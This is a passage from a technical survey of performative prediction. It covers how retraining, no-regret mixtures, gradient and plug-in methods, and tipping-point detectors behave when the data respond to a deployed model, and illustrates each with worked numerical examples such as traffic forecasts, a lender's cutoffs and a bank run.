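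For the traffic forecast, the method tries 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.563, 0.531 and 0.516. An equal mixture of 0.5 and 0.516 is stable to within 0.008. Retraining on all past data takes about 280 rounds to come within 0.01.

In general the method needs about d·log(1/ε) deployments, up to further logarithmic factors. The total data needed grows roughly as d/ε², or d/ε for strongly convex losses. With 10 parameters and ε = 0.001, that is about 70 deployments before constants, compared with about a million for gradient descent on a convex loss. But the number for gradient descent doesn't depend directly on d, so with 100,000 parameters and ε = 0.01, gradient descent would need about 10,000 deployments and the new method about 460,000.

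Farina and Perdomo also prove that, when ε is below roughly 1/d, no method can always succeed with substantially fewer deployments than the smaller of 1/ε² and d·log(1/ε). Their proof constructs a population whose data reveal only the height and slope of an unknown convex function at the deployed model. The average of a stable mixture then lies close to the function's minimum. Finding a stable mixture is therefore at least as hard as approximating that minimum, a problem that already has good lower bounds.

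### From a mixture back to one model

Many organisations would prefer to deploy a single model. When ρ is at most 1 and the classical assumptions hold, they can average the parameters of the models in the mixture, but only if the mixture meets a slightly stronger condition. Let S(θ) be the average gradient of the loss at θ on the data that deploying θ produces. Farina and Perdomo call a mixture *EVI-stable*, after "expected variational inequality", if the average of S(θ)·(θ − θ′) over the mixture is at most ε for every rival θ′. This condition replaces each difference in loss with its linear approximation. The elimination method produces EVI-stable mixtures, although for strongly convex losses it needs more data per deployment to meet the stronger condition at the same ε.

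Ordinary stability does not guarantee that a mixture is close to the stable model, even when feedback is weak. Suppose deploying θ produces an outcome of exactly 2θ/3. Then ρ is 2/3 under squared error, the only stable model is 0, and plain retraining would find it quickly. A mixture that uses 0 a quarter of the time and 1 the rest of the time is still exactly stable by the ordinary definition, because its outcomes average ½ and the best fixed forecast, ½, has the same error as the mixture. But the mixture's average model is ¾, which is not stable because deploying it produces an outcome of ½.

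For an EVI-stable mixture, Farina and Perdomo show that the average model is stable to within

ε + ½(Lβ − γ) × (a measure of how widely the mixture is spread).

When ρ is at most 1, the second term is zero or negative, so averaging adds no error. The number of deployments doesn't grow as ρ approaches 1, whereas ordinary retraining may need more and more rounds. This is also the first method that works from finite samples at ρ = 1.

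But near that limit, a nearly stable model can be some distance from the stable one. With squared error, ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.0001, the guarantee allows a distance of up to 0.32. Above ρ = 1, the second term can be positive, so averaging may fail, as in the traffic forecast.

### When the loss counts mistakes

The no-regret theorem applies to any bounded loss for which a deterministic no-regret algorithm exists. No such algorithm exists for zero-one loss, which counts wrong decisions. Suppose the traffic service can announce only "jam" or "clear", and drivers always respond in a way that makes the announcement wrong. The service then makes T mistakes in T days. Repeating one of the two announcements every day would have matched at least half of the recorded outcomes, so the regret is at least T/2.

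In other online problems, choosing at random would solve this, because the opponent must act before seeing the draw. Here drivers hear the announcement before they act, so whichever announcement is drawn each day turns out wrong. As a result, no mixture of the two announcements comes within ½ of stability. Publishing a probability instead of a verdict solves the problem.

Farina and Perdomo prove a similar limit for a continuous loss that is not convex. In their example, the data always equal the deployed model, but the loss, 1 − (θ − z)², falls as the model moves away from the data. Every mixture falls short of stability by at least ¼. The guarantees above therefore depend on convexity and don't extend to the non-convex losses of neural networks.

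The guarantees also don't cover a lender that retrains its cutoff to minimise mistakes, like the one whose cutoff climbs to 60 and then falls back to 50. That lender could instead fit a logistic regression to predict repayment and apply a fixed cutoff to the predicted probability. The training loss is then convex, and the cutoff affects only how applicants respond, however abruptly they do so. But the guarantee would apply to the log loss, not the number of wrong decisions.

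### Runs and permanent departures

Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to populations with a memory. Let the data in round t come from a distribution Dₜ that may depend in any way on every model deployed so far. They call a sequence of models stable if

average over t of E[ℓ(z; θₜ)] ≤ min over θ of the average over t of E[ℓ(z; θ)] + o(1),

where z comes from Dₜ on both sides and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as T grows. The same proof shows that no-regret algorithms produce such sequences. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj needed the effects of the past to fade, but this result doesn't.

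The comparison is weak because it judges each rival on the data that arose, even if the rival would have led to a different history. If Merton's imaginary bank fails for good the first time anybody publishes a failure probability above ½, a forecaster who starts at 0.6 destroys it on the first day and, after retraining on all past data, publishes 1 from then on. Over 1,000 days the forecaster's average squared error is 0.00016, compared with zero for the best fixed forecast, so the sequence is almost perfectly stable. A forecast of 0.4 would have saved the bank, but on the recorded data its squared error is 0.36 a day.

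A second problem is that averaging over time can hide a disaster. If the largest possible loss is 1, one disastrous round in 1,000 adds at most 0.001 to the average. A failed bank also doesn't generate another 999 days of data, so a guarantee for large T is of little use for a bank run that happens once.

Similarly, users who leave permanently in the first ten rounds make up a shrinking share of the average, so the condition becomes easier to meet without them. An insurer that has lost all its low-cost customers also meets the condition if it charges the rest exactly what they cost.

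If responses don't depend on past deployments, the learner can keep drawing from the mixture after the T rounds, because each model will produce the same kind of data as before. If they do, redeploying an old model creates a new history and may produce different data, so the theorem's guarantee covers only the T rounds that have already happened.

### Strong feedback around a stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, returns to ordinary retraining and shows that it can settle under very strong feedback if the response has a particular form. A video site's predicted watch time, for example, affects how prominently it shows a video, and so how long people watch. Suppose that average watch time is

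αf*(x) + βh(x),

where f*(x) is the video's quality, which doesn't depend on the model, and h(x) is the deployed prediction. Hardt calls f* a stable signal. The site retrains using squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. Each round then replaces the prediction f with

(αf* + βf)/(1 + δ).

This converges if |β| < 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence for feedback of any finite strength. The limit is αf*/(1 + δ − β), a multiple of the signal.

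Suppose two videos have qualities of 1 and 2, with α = 1, β = 3 and δ = 5, and the site starts with predictions in the wrong order.

| Round | Prediction for quality 1 | Prediction for quality 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Eventually | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The site recovers the right order of the videos after three rounds, but its predictions are still far too low. People end up watching for 2 and 4 minutes, six times as long as predicted. Without the penalty, the only stable predictions would be −0.5 and −1, which are impossible watch times and put the videos in the wrong order.

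If only the order matters, the site can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed size after each round. With positive feedback, the predictions then turn towards the signal, and a measure of the angle between them is multiplied by at most β/(α + β) each round. When the model contributes 90% of the response and quality 10%, this measure falls at least tenfold in about 22 rounds.

Hardt also shows how to skip most of the retraining. Two consecutive updates are enough to calculate the feedback, L, because each change in the model is L times the one before. The lender whose forecasts run 0, 4, 6 can divide the second change by the first to get L = 0.5, then calculate the stable forecast as 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8. This shortcut is misleading at a jump. The traffic forecasts 0, 1, 0 give L = −1 and a forecast of ½, which is not stable.

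These results allow the mix of people or items in the data to change abruptly. But they require the best-fitting prediction to be a linear function of the deployed one, plus a constant, which excludes most of the thresholds in the earlier examples. If the site shows videos in order of their scores, two videos can stay in the wrong order forever, like the two songs on the music site. A penalty doesn't help, because it shrinks both scores by the same factor. Hardt's suggestion that retraining eventually ranks items by quality therefore depends on people responding in proportion to the scores.

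The model must also be flexible enough to fit each kind of person or item separately, or its errors must not depend on the mix of kinds in the data. An insurer that charges everyone the same price does not meet this condition. Every kind must also remain in the data, so no group can leave completely.

Hardt applies the same idea to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. If a tenth of each new training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's distance from the distribution of human text falls by 10% a round. If developers instead keep all old data and each addition is a tenth human, the distance falls only as t^(−0.1), so the number of rounds must grow about 1,000-fold to halve it. With unlimited data and perfect fitting in every round, as these calculations assume, a small supply of human text can therefore bring models back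 toward the human distribution. The calculations don't establish how much human text a real model needs.

### Assumptions and guarantees

The table lists what each result requires of the response and the loss. "Classical" means a smooth, strongly convex loss. Results for mixtures allow a small error.

| Response | Loss | What survives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, ρ below 1 | Classical | Retraining converges to the only stable model | Perdomo and colleagues |
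| Continuous, ρ at most 1 | Classical | The average of an EVI-stable mixture is nearly stable | Farina and Perdomo |
| Continuous, ρ finite and clearly above 1 | Classical | A stable model exists, but finding one is PPAD-hard in general | Anagnostides and colleagues |
| Any, including jumps | Convex | An equal mixture of no-regret models is stable to within Regret/T | Farina and Perdomo |
| Any, including jumps | Convex | About d·log(1/ε) deployments are enough to find a stable mixture | Farina and Perdomo |
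| Outcomes may jump, features don't respond | Squared error, yes-or-no outcomes | Randomised, multicalibrated forecasts are stable | Perdomo |
| Any, with memory | Convex | The sequence of models is stable on the data that arose | Farina and Perdomo |
| Any, including jumps | Not convex | Nothing in general, even for mixtures | Farina and Perdomo |
| Linear feedback of any finite strength around a stable signal | Squared error with a large enough penalty | Retraining converges to a multiple of the signal | Hardt |

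## Whether the best model can be found, and how to detect a threshold

A stable model is the best fit to the data that results from using it, but a different model might perform far better on the data that results from its own use. A stable model can therefore be far worse than the best one, even when feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge.

### A stable model that is also the worst

Suppose a model is a number θ between −10 and 10, and deploying it produces an outcome of exactly z = 0.8θ. The loss is ½θ² − θz. For any given outcome, this is smallest at θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies the model by 0.8. The feedback strength ρ is 0.8, and retraining converges to 0, the only stable model. But the performative risk is

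½θ² − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ²,

which is 0 at θ = 0 and −30 at θ = 10 or −10. A learner that started from one of the best models would retrain its way to the worst.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) uses this construction to prove that the gap between a stable model and an optimal one can be arbitrarily large. The gap arises because the loss equals ½(θ − z)² − ½z², where the first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards large outcomes. Retraining treats the data as fixed, so it ignores the second term. A shop that wants accurate sales forecasts and high sales has a loss of roughly this kind.

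Earlier work showed that stable and optimal models are within 2L_zL/γ of each other, where L_z is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the data. In this example the bound is 16, which is too loose to be useful because the best models are only 10 away from the stable one.

Miller and colleagues also prove that the performative risk is convex, and so free of misleading local minima, if ρ is at most ½ and the response meets a condition called mixture dominance. Under this condition, no fixed model has a higher loss on the data produced by a weighted average of two models than on a mix of the two models' data with the same weights. Retraining converges for ρ up to 1, so between ½ and 1 it can converge to the worst model. The risk can be convex at any feedback strength if the model only shifts the data by an amount proportional to θ, as the lender's single forecast does.

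Calibrated forecasts can also perform much worse than the best ones. In Perdomo's example, the event's probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to ½ and one point below any higher forecast. Mixing ½ with a slightly higher forecast passes the continuous calibration tests, but the squared error is about 0.25, the highest that any forecast produces, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes because they hardly vary. A forecast of 0 would make the event happen 1% of the time, for a squared error of 0.01, and a forecast of 1 would have the same error.

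Plain retraining would move away from those good forecasts too. Starting from 0, it would move to 0.01, then 0.02, and reach ½ after 50 rounds, with the error rising throughout.

### An optimum at the edge of a jump

Suppose now that the traffic service's road jams if its forecast θ is below 0.6 and stays clear otherwise. Under squared error, the performative risk is

- (1 − θ)² if θ is below 0.6
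- θ² if θ is 0.6 or more.

As θ rises towards 0.6, the risk falls towards 0.16, but at 0.6 it jumps to 0.36. No best model exists, because for any forecast below 0.6, a slightly higher one that is still below 0.6 has a lower risk.

The lack of an optimum matters little by itself, since a forecast of 0.599 has a risk of 0.161. But the good forecasts lie just below the threshold, and the risk jumps at the threshold. A service that believed the threshold was 0.6 might publish 0.59. If the threshold were really 0.58, the risk would be 0.35 instead of 0.17.

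The service should therefore leave a margin. If its estimate of the threshold has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02, aiming at the estimate gives an average risk of 0.28. Aiming 0.036 below it gives 0.20, the lowest risk any fixed margin can achieve, though the forecast still exceeds the threshold about 4% of the time. A stable mixture, which uses forecasts on both sides of 0.6, has a risk of about 0.24, which is worse than either a good single forecast or a sensible margin.

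### Following the gradient

An obvious approach is gradient descent on the performative risk. One part of its gradient is the ordinary gradient, which treats the data as fixed. The other part accounts for how the data change with the model, which the learner has to estimate. *Performative gradient descent*, from *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021), starts with several ordinary updates, then uses the data from recent deployments to estimate both parts. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, the method describes the data as a mixture of normal distributions whose centres move with the model.

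A jump has no slope to estimate. Take a simple version that compares only the last two deployments, with a step size of 0.1, and start the traffic service at 0.5. It publishes

0.50, 0.60, 0.28, 0.56, 0.65, 0.18.

Below the threshold, jams happen every day and the estimated response is zero, so the method moves up towards 0.6 and goes past it. The estimated response is then huge, so the method moves back much too far.

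Derivative-free methods deploy slightly altered models and compare the resulting losses instead of using the gradient formula. They are reliable when the performative risk is convex, but in the traffic example it is not.

When a population adapts slowly, the data from one round can also understate its response. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extends the gradient method to such populations and proves that the extended method converges under the paper's assumptions. Slow adaptation would make the danger at a jump harder to see.

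### Modelling the response

Instead of estimating slopes as it goes, a learner can fit a model of the whole distribution map and then optimise against it. Miller and colleagues do this in two stages for data that shift in proportion to the model. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, generalise the idea:

1. Choose a family of possible distribution maps.
2. Deploy a varied set of models and record the data from each.
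3. Find the map in the family that fits these data best.
4. Calculate which model would have the lowest performative risk if that map were correct.

Two errors remain. The statistical error shrinks as 1/√n with n observations. The misspecification error, which arises when the true map is not in the family, does not shrink as n grows.

Suppose the traffic service tries forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1 and fits a straight line to the outcomes. With unlimited data, its estimate of the probability of a jam is 1.32 − 1.44θ. The estimated risk is then 3.88θ² − 4.08θ + 1.32, which is lowest at θ = 0.53. The true risk there is 0.22, compared with the 0.16 that the service could approach. The estimated risk curve is smooth and doesn't show the jump in the true risk, so the service landed on the safe side of the jump by luck.

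*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) bounds the distance between the fitted optimum and the true one. The bound requires a smoothly varying family of maps and strong convexity of either the true or the estimated risk. The paper suggests assuming convexity of the estimated risk, since the true map is usually unknown. As the straight-line example shows, the estimated risk can be convex even when the true risk has a jump, so the guarantee depends on how well the family fits the true map.

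A learner that knows the response is a single step does much better. After 100 random forecasts between 0 and 1, the highest one that produced a jam is typically about 0.01 below the threshold. Publishing that forecast again gives a risk of about 0.17.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a more cautious variant, which minimises the risk under the worst map in a set around the best guess. If the service knew only that the threshold was between 0.57 and 0.63, it would publish a forecast just below 0.57, for a risk of 0.185. This amounts to choosing a margin, and it protects the service only if the set includes maps with jumps.

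### Searching with confidence bounds

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, make no assumption about the form of the response, but they do require a finite sensitivity L. Their starting point is that deploying θ reveals more than θ's own loss. The learner can calculate how any other model θ′ would have scored on the same data. The true performative risk of θ′ differs from that score by at most

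L_z · L · ‖θ′ − θ‖.

The learner can then rule out poor models without deploying anything near them. If the data didn't respond to the model, one deployment with enough data would show which model is best. The method does not need a convex loss, and it eventually finds a nearly optimal model.

However, it can be extremely slow. After T deployments, the excess risk of the final model shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(d+2)), where d is at most the number of parameters and can be smaller if few models are close to optimal. With d = 10, halving the excess risk takes about 4,000 times as many deployments. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore expect a fitted map to do better when data are scarce and the family is not too wrong.

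At a jump, L is infinite, so the bounds are infinitely wide and the learner cannot rule out any model. If the learner assumes a finite L anyway, its bounds can be false. Suppose the traffic service assumes L = 0.5 and deploys a forecast of 0.5. The road jams every day, and a forecast of 0.7 would have had an error of 0.09 on those data. With L_z = 2, the service concludes that the risk of 0.7 is at most 0.29, but the true risk is 0.49.

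Deploying 0.7 would reveal the mistake, because the data would move by 1 when the model changed by 0.2. Two deployments can refute an assumed sensitivity, but no finite number can confirm one, because a jump may lie between two models the learner has tried.

### Hard in general, easier for a few decisions

In strategic classification, finding the classifier with the lowest performative risk is NP-hard, as Hardt and co-authors showed in 2016. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it is PLS-hard even to find a local optimum, where no change to the decision for a single type of applicant would reduce the risk.

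PLS covers problems in which a solution always exists because improvements eventually run out, though reaching that point may take exponentially many steps. A standard example is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that moving any one point to the other group would not increase the total weight of the links between the groups. Most computer scientists doubt that an efficient algorithm exists for all of these problems.

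Both are worst-case results for classifiers that can accept or reject any combination of many applicant types. The example lender uses a single score and knows what it costs applicants to adjust, so it can compare cutoffs and find that 70 is best.

Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, get a positive result by restricting the problem differently. They assume that a decision can change a person's yes-or-no outcome but not their features, and that only finitely many decisions are available. The outcome may depend on the decision in any way, so the result also covers cutoffs.

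The method needs data from randomly assigned decisions. It fits a model of the outcome under each decision, then repeatedly corrects the model wherever it mispredicts the results of some decision rule. The amount of data needed grows polynomially with the number of decisions and the accuracy required, but only logarithmically with the number of rules compared.

The same model can serve opposing goals. Suppose a school can flag students for tutoring, and 60% of a group graduate without a flag and 80% with one. A school that wants more graduates should flag the group, but a school that wants its flags to identify future dropouts should not, because flagging would be wrong for 80% of the students and not flagging would be wrong for only 40%. A school can switch between these goals without collecting new data.

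An optimum also exists when the set of decisions is finite. If the traffic service could publish only whole percentages, 59% would be the best forecast, with a risk of 0.168. But the result excludes strategic classification, where features change, and it assumes that each person's outcome depends only on the decision about that person, so it doesn't cover depositors who withdraw their money because others have.

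### Testing at a cutoff

All these methods work better if the learner knows whether the response has a threshold and where it is. Ordinary records often can't show this. If a lender's score is a fixed, continuous function of income, everybody with the same income has the same score, so the data can't separate the effect of the score from that of income. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that no amount of data can identify the effect of such predictions without further assumptions.

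A known cutoff allows regression discontinuity, the method behind the Wisconsin estimates. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that this method can identify the prediction's effect everywhere if the features and the prediction contribute separately to the outcome, but otherwise only near the cutoff. They also point out that organisations must record the predictions they made, which many datasets leave out.

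The method has further limits for finding jumps. It can test only cutoffs the researcher already knows about, and it is unreliable if people can choose which side they are on, as strategic applicants do. As in Wisconsin, a gap between individuals on either side of the cutoff also does not necessarily mean that the distribution map jumps.

Randomising the cutoff covers a wider range of scores. A lender could draw each applicant's cutoff at random between 600 and 640. Applicants who scored 620 would have an even chance of approval, and the lender could compare approved and rejected applicants at every score in between. Adding a little random noise to each prediction works similarly, but the lender learns only about models whose predictions fall within the range of the noise. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues warn that randomising may harm users, make the service less valuable, or conflict with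 lending rules if it means assigning interest rates at random.

Randomising among individuals can also miss a collective threshold. Showing a bleak forecast to a few depositors doesn't reveal what happens when all of them see it. The experimenter has to vary the model between separate populations instead. An experiment on fifty similar towns, with forecasts spaced evenly from 0.5 to 0.7, would locate a shared threshold to within about 0.004. It couldn't distinguish a jump from a very steep slope, but the difference would hardly matter for choosing a forecast.

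### Releasing a model in stages

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend small updates to the current model. Their theory shows why this works when responses are gradual. If raising a prediction by 1 raises the outcome by α, a new model that fits the old data perfectly on average will have extra squared error once it is in use. This extra error equals α² times the average squared change in predictions, so halving the update cuts it to a quarter.

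When responses jump, keeping updates small doesn't guarantee that a fitted model stays accurate. For example, a model fitted while the traffic service publishes 0.59 predicts a jam and is always right, but it is always wrong once the service moves to 0.60.

Many companies instead release a new model to a small share of users first. This catches faults that affect each user separately, but it can miss a threshold that depends on how many people respond. If only a tenth of drivers see the new forecast, the rest keep using the road and it may still jam. A ten-stage release could therefore show no problem until the last stage.

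### Early-warning signals

Some systems show signs of an approaching tipping point. As the current outcome becomes less stable, the system recovers more slowly from small shocks, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. Its fluctuations grow, and each observation resembles the previous one more closely.

If the self-fulfilling logistic response from earlier has a steepness of k = 8, the low forecast disappears when the outside pressure c reaches 1.07. The next table assumes that the forecaster retrains after every shock.

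| Pressure c | Share of a small shock left after one round | Rounds until a tenth is left | Variance of forecasts, if each round's shocks have variance 1 | Upward shock that tips the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 2 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 2 | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 71% | 7 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 1.05 | 86% | 15 | 3.7 | 0.05 |

Most of the warning comes late. Halfway to the tipping point, recovery looks almost normal.

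A true jump may come without warning. In the lender example, reliable borrowers leave once the forecast reaches 6 cents, which adds 3 cents to the lender's losses. If the base loss rises gradually from 4 to 5.9 cents, the forecast rises with it, and a small forecast error still disappears completely in one round. Recovery slows when the slope of the response approaches 1, but here the slope is 0 until the jump.

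*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) tests a warning rule for systems that do slow down. The rule raises an alarm when, three times in a row, an accelerating curve fits the rise in variance clearly better than a straight line. In simulations, it detected 93–100% of approaching transitions, depending on the system, and gave no false alarms in 200 runs of two systems that had no transition.

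The rule was much worse at locating the tipping point. Its estimate was off by no more than 10% of the distance from the starting conditions in 21–91% of the detected cases, and early alarms tended to be less accurate. Masuda did not apply the rule to real data, because evidence that variance rises this way in practice is still limited. The rule also needs a lot of data. Each variance came from 100 observations, and the first possible alarm comes at the tenth setting, so a lender that treated each year's model as one setting could not get an alarm until the tenth year.

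*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on 15 simulated and real datasets. The paper's own method, TipPFN, is a neural network trained on simulated transitions, and it can also use a few complete examples from the system being studied. The table gives each method's AUC for telling approaching transitions from other periods, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

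| Data | Rising variance | TipPFN with two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated transitions of the types used in training | 0.54–0.64 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Simulated transitions caused by rapid change | 0.27–0.48 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Extinction of water-flea populations | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| A laboratory system that starts to oscillate | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Average of all 15 datasets | 0.57 | 0.84 |

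The second row covers systems that always have a stable state but can't keep up with it when it moves too fast. These transitions, like those caused by a single large shock, can happen without pronounced slowing down. TipPFN did far better than rising variance on the simulations, partly because some of its input variables there carried information about the outside pressure. On two of the three real or partly real datasets, neither method did much better than guessing. None of the 15 involved people responding to a deployed model.

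Even a detector with an AUC of 0.84 would produce many false alarms. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, it could catch about 76% of approaching transitions while raising false alarms in 24% of other cases. If one market in fifty were about to tip, only about 6% of the alarms would be right.

### Experiments near an irreversible threshold

Instead of waiting for natural shocks, a learner could disturb the system deliberately and time its recovery, but this test can cause the change it is meant to predict. The last column of the logistic table shows that raising the forecast by 0.1 is harmless at c = 0 and barely safe at c = 1.0, but causes the change at c = 1.05.

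Searching for the threshold by trial has a similar problem. If every crossing can be undone, the traffic service can keep halving the search range and locate the threshold to within 0.01 in seven trials, though some of those trials will cross it. If the first crossing is permanent, as when a bank fails or customers leave for good, the service has to work upwards in small steps. It then learns where the threshold is only by crossing it, which is too late to help that population.

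Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point to research on constrained exploration as a possible safeguard. These methods limit a learner to actions that the available evidence suggests are safe, but a guarantee that assumes nearby models have similar effects fails at a jump. Testing on separate populations limits the damage, provided that their thresholds resemble those of the main population. A bank can test a new savings rate in one small branch, but there is no smaller copy of a large bank's depositors on which to test a warning that the bank may fail.
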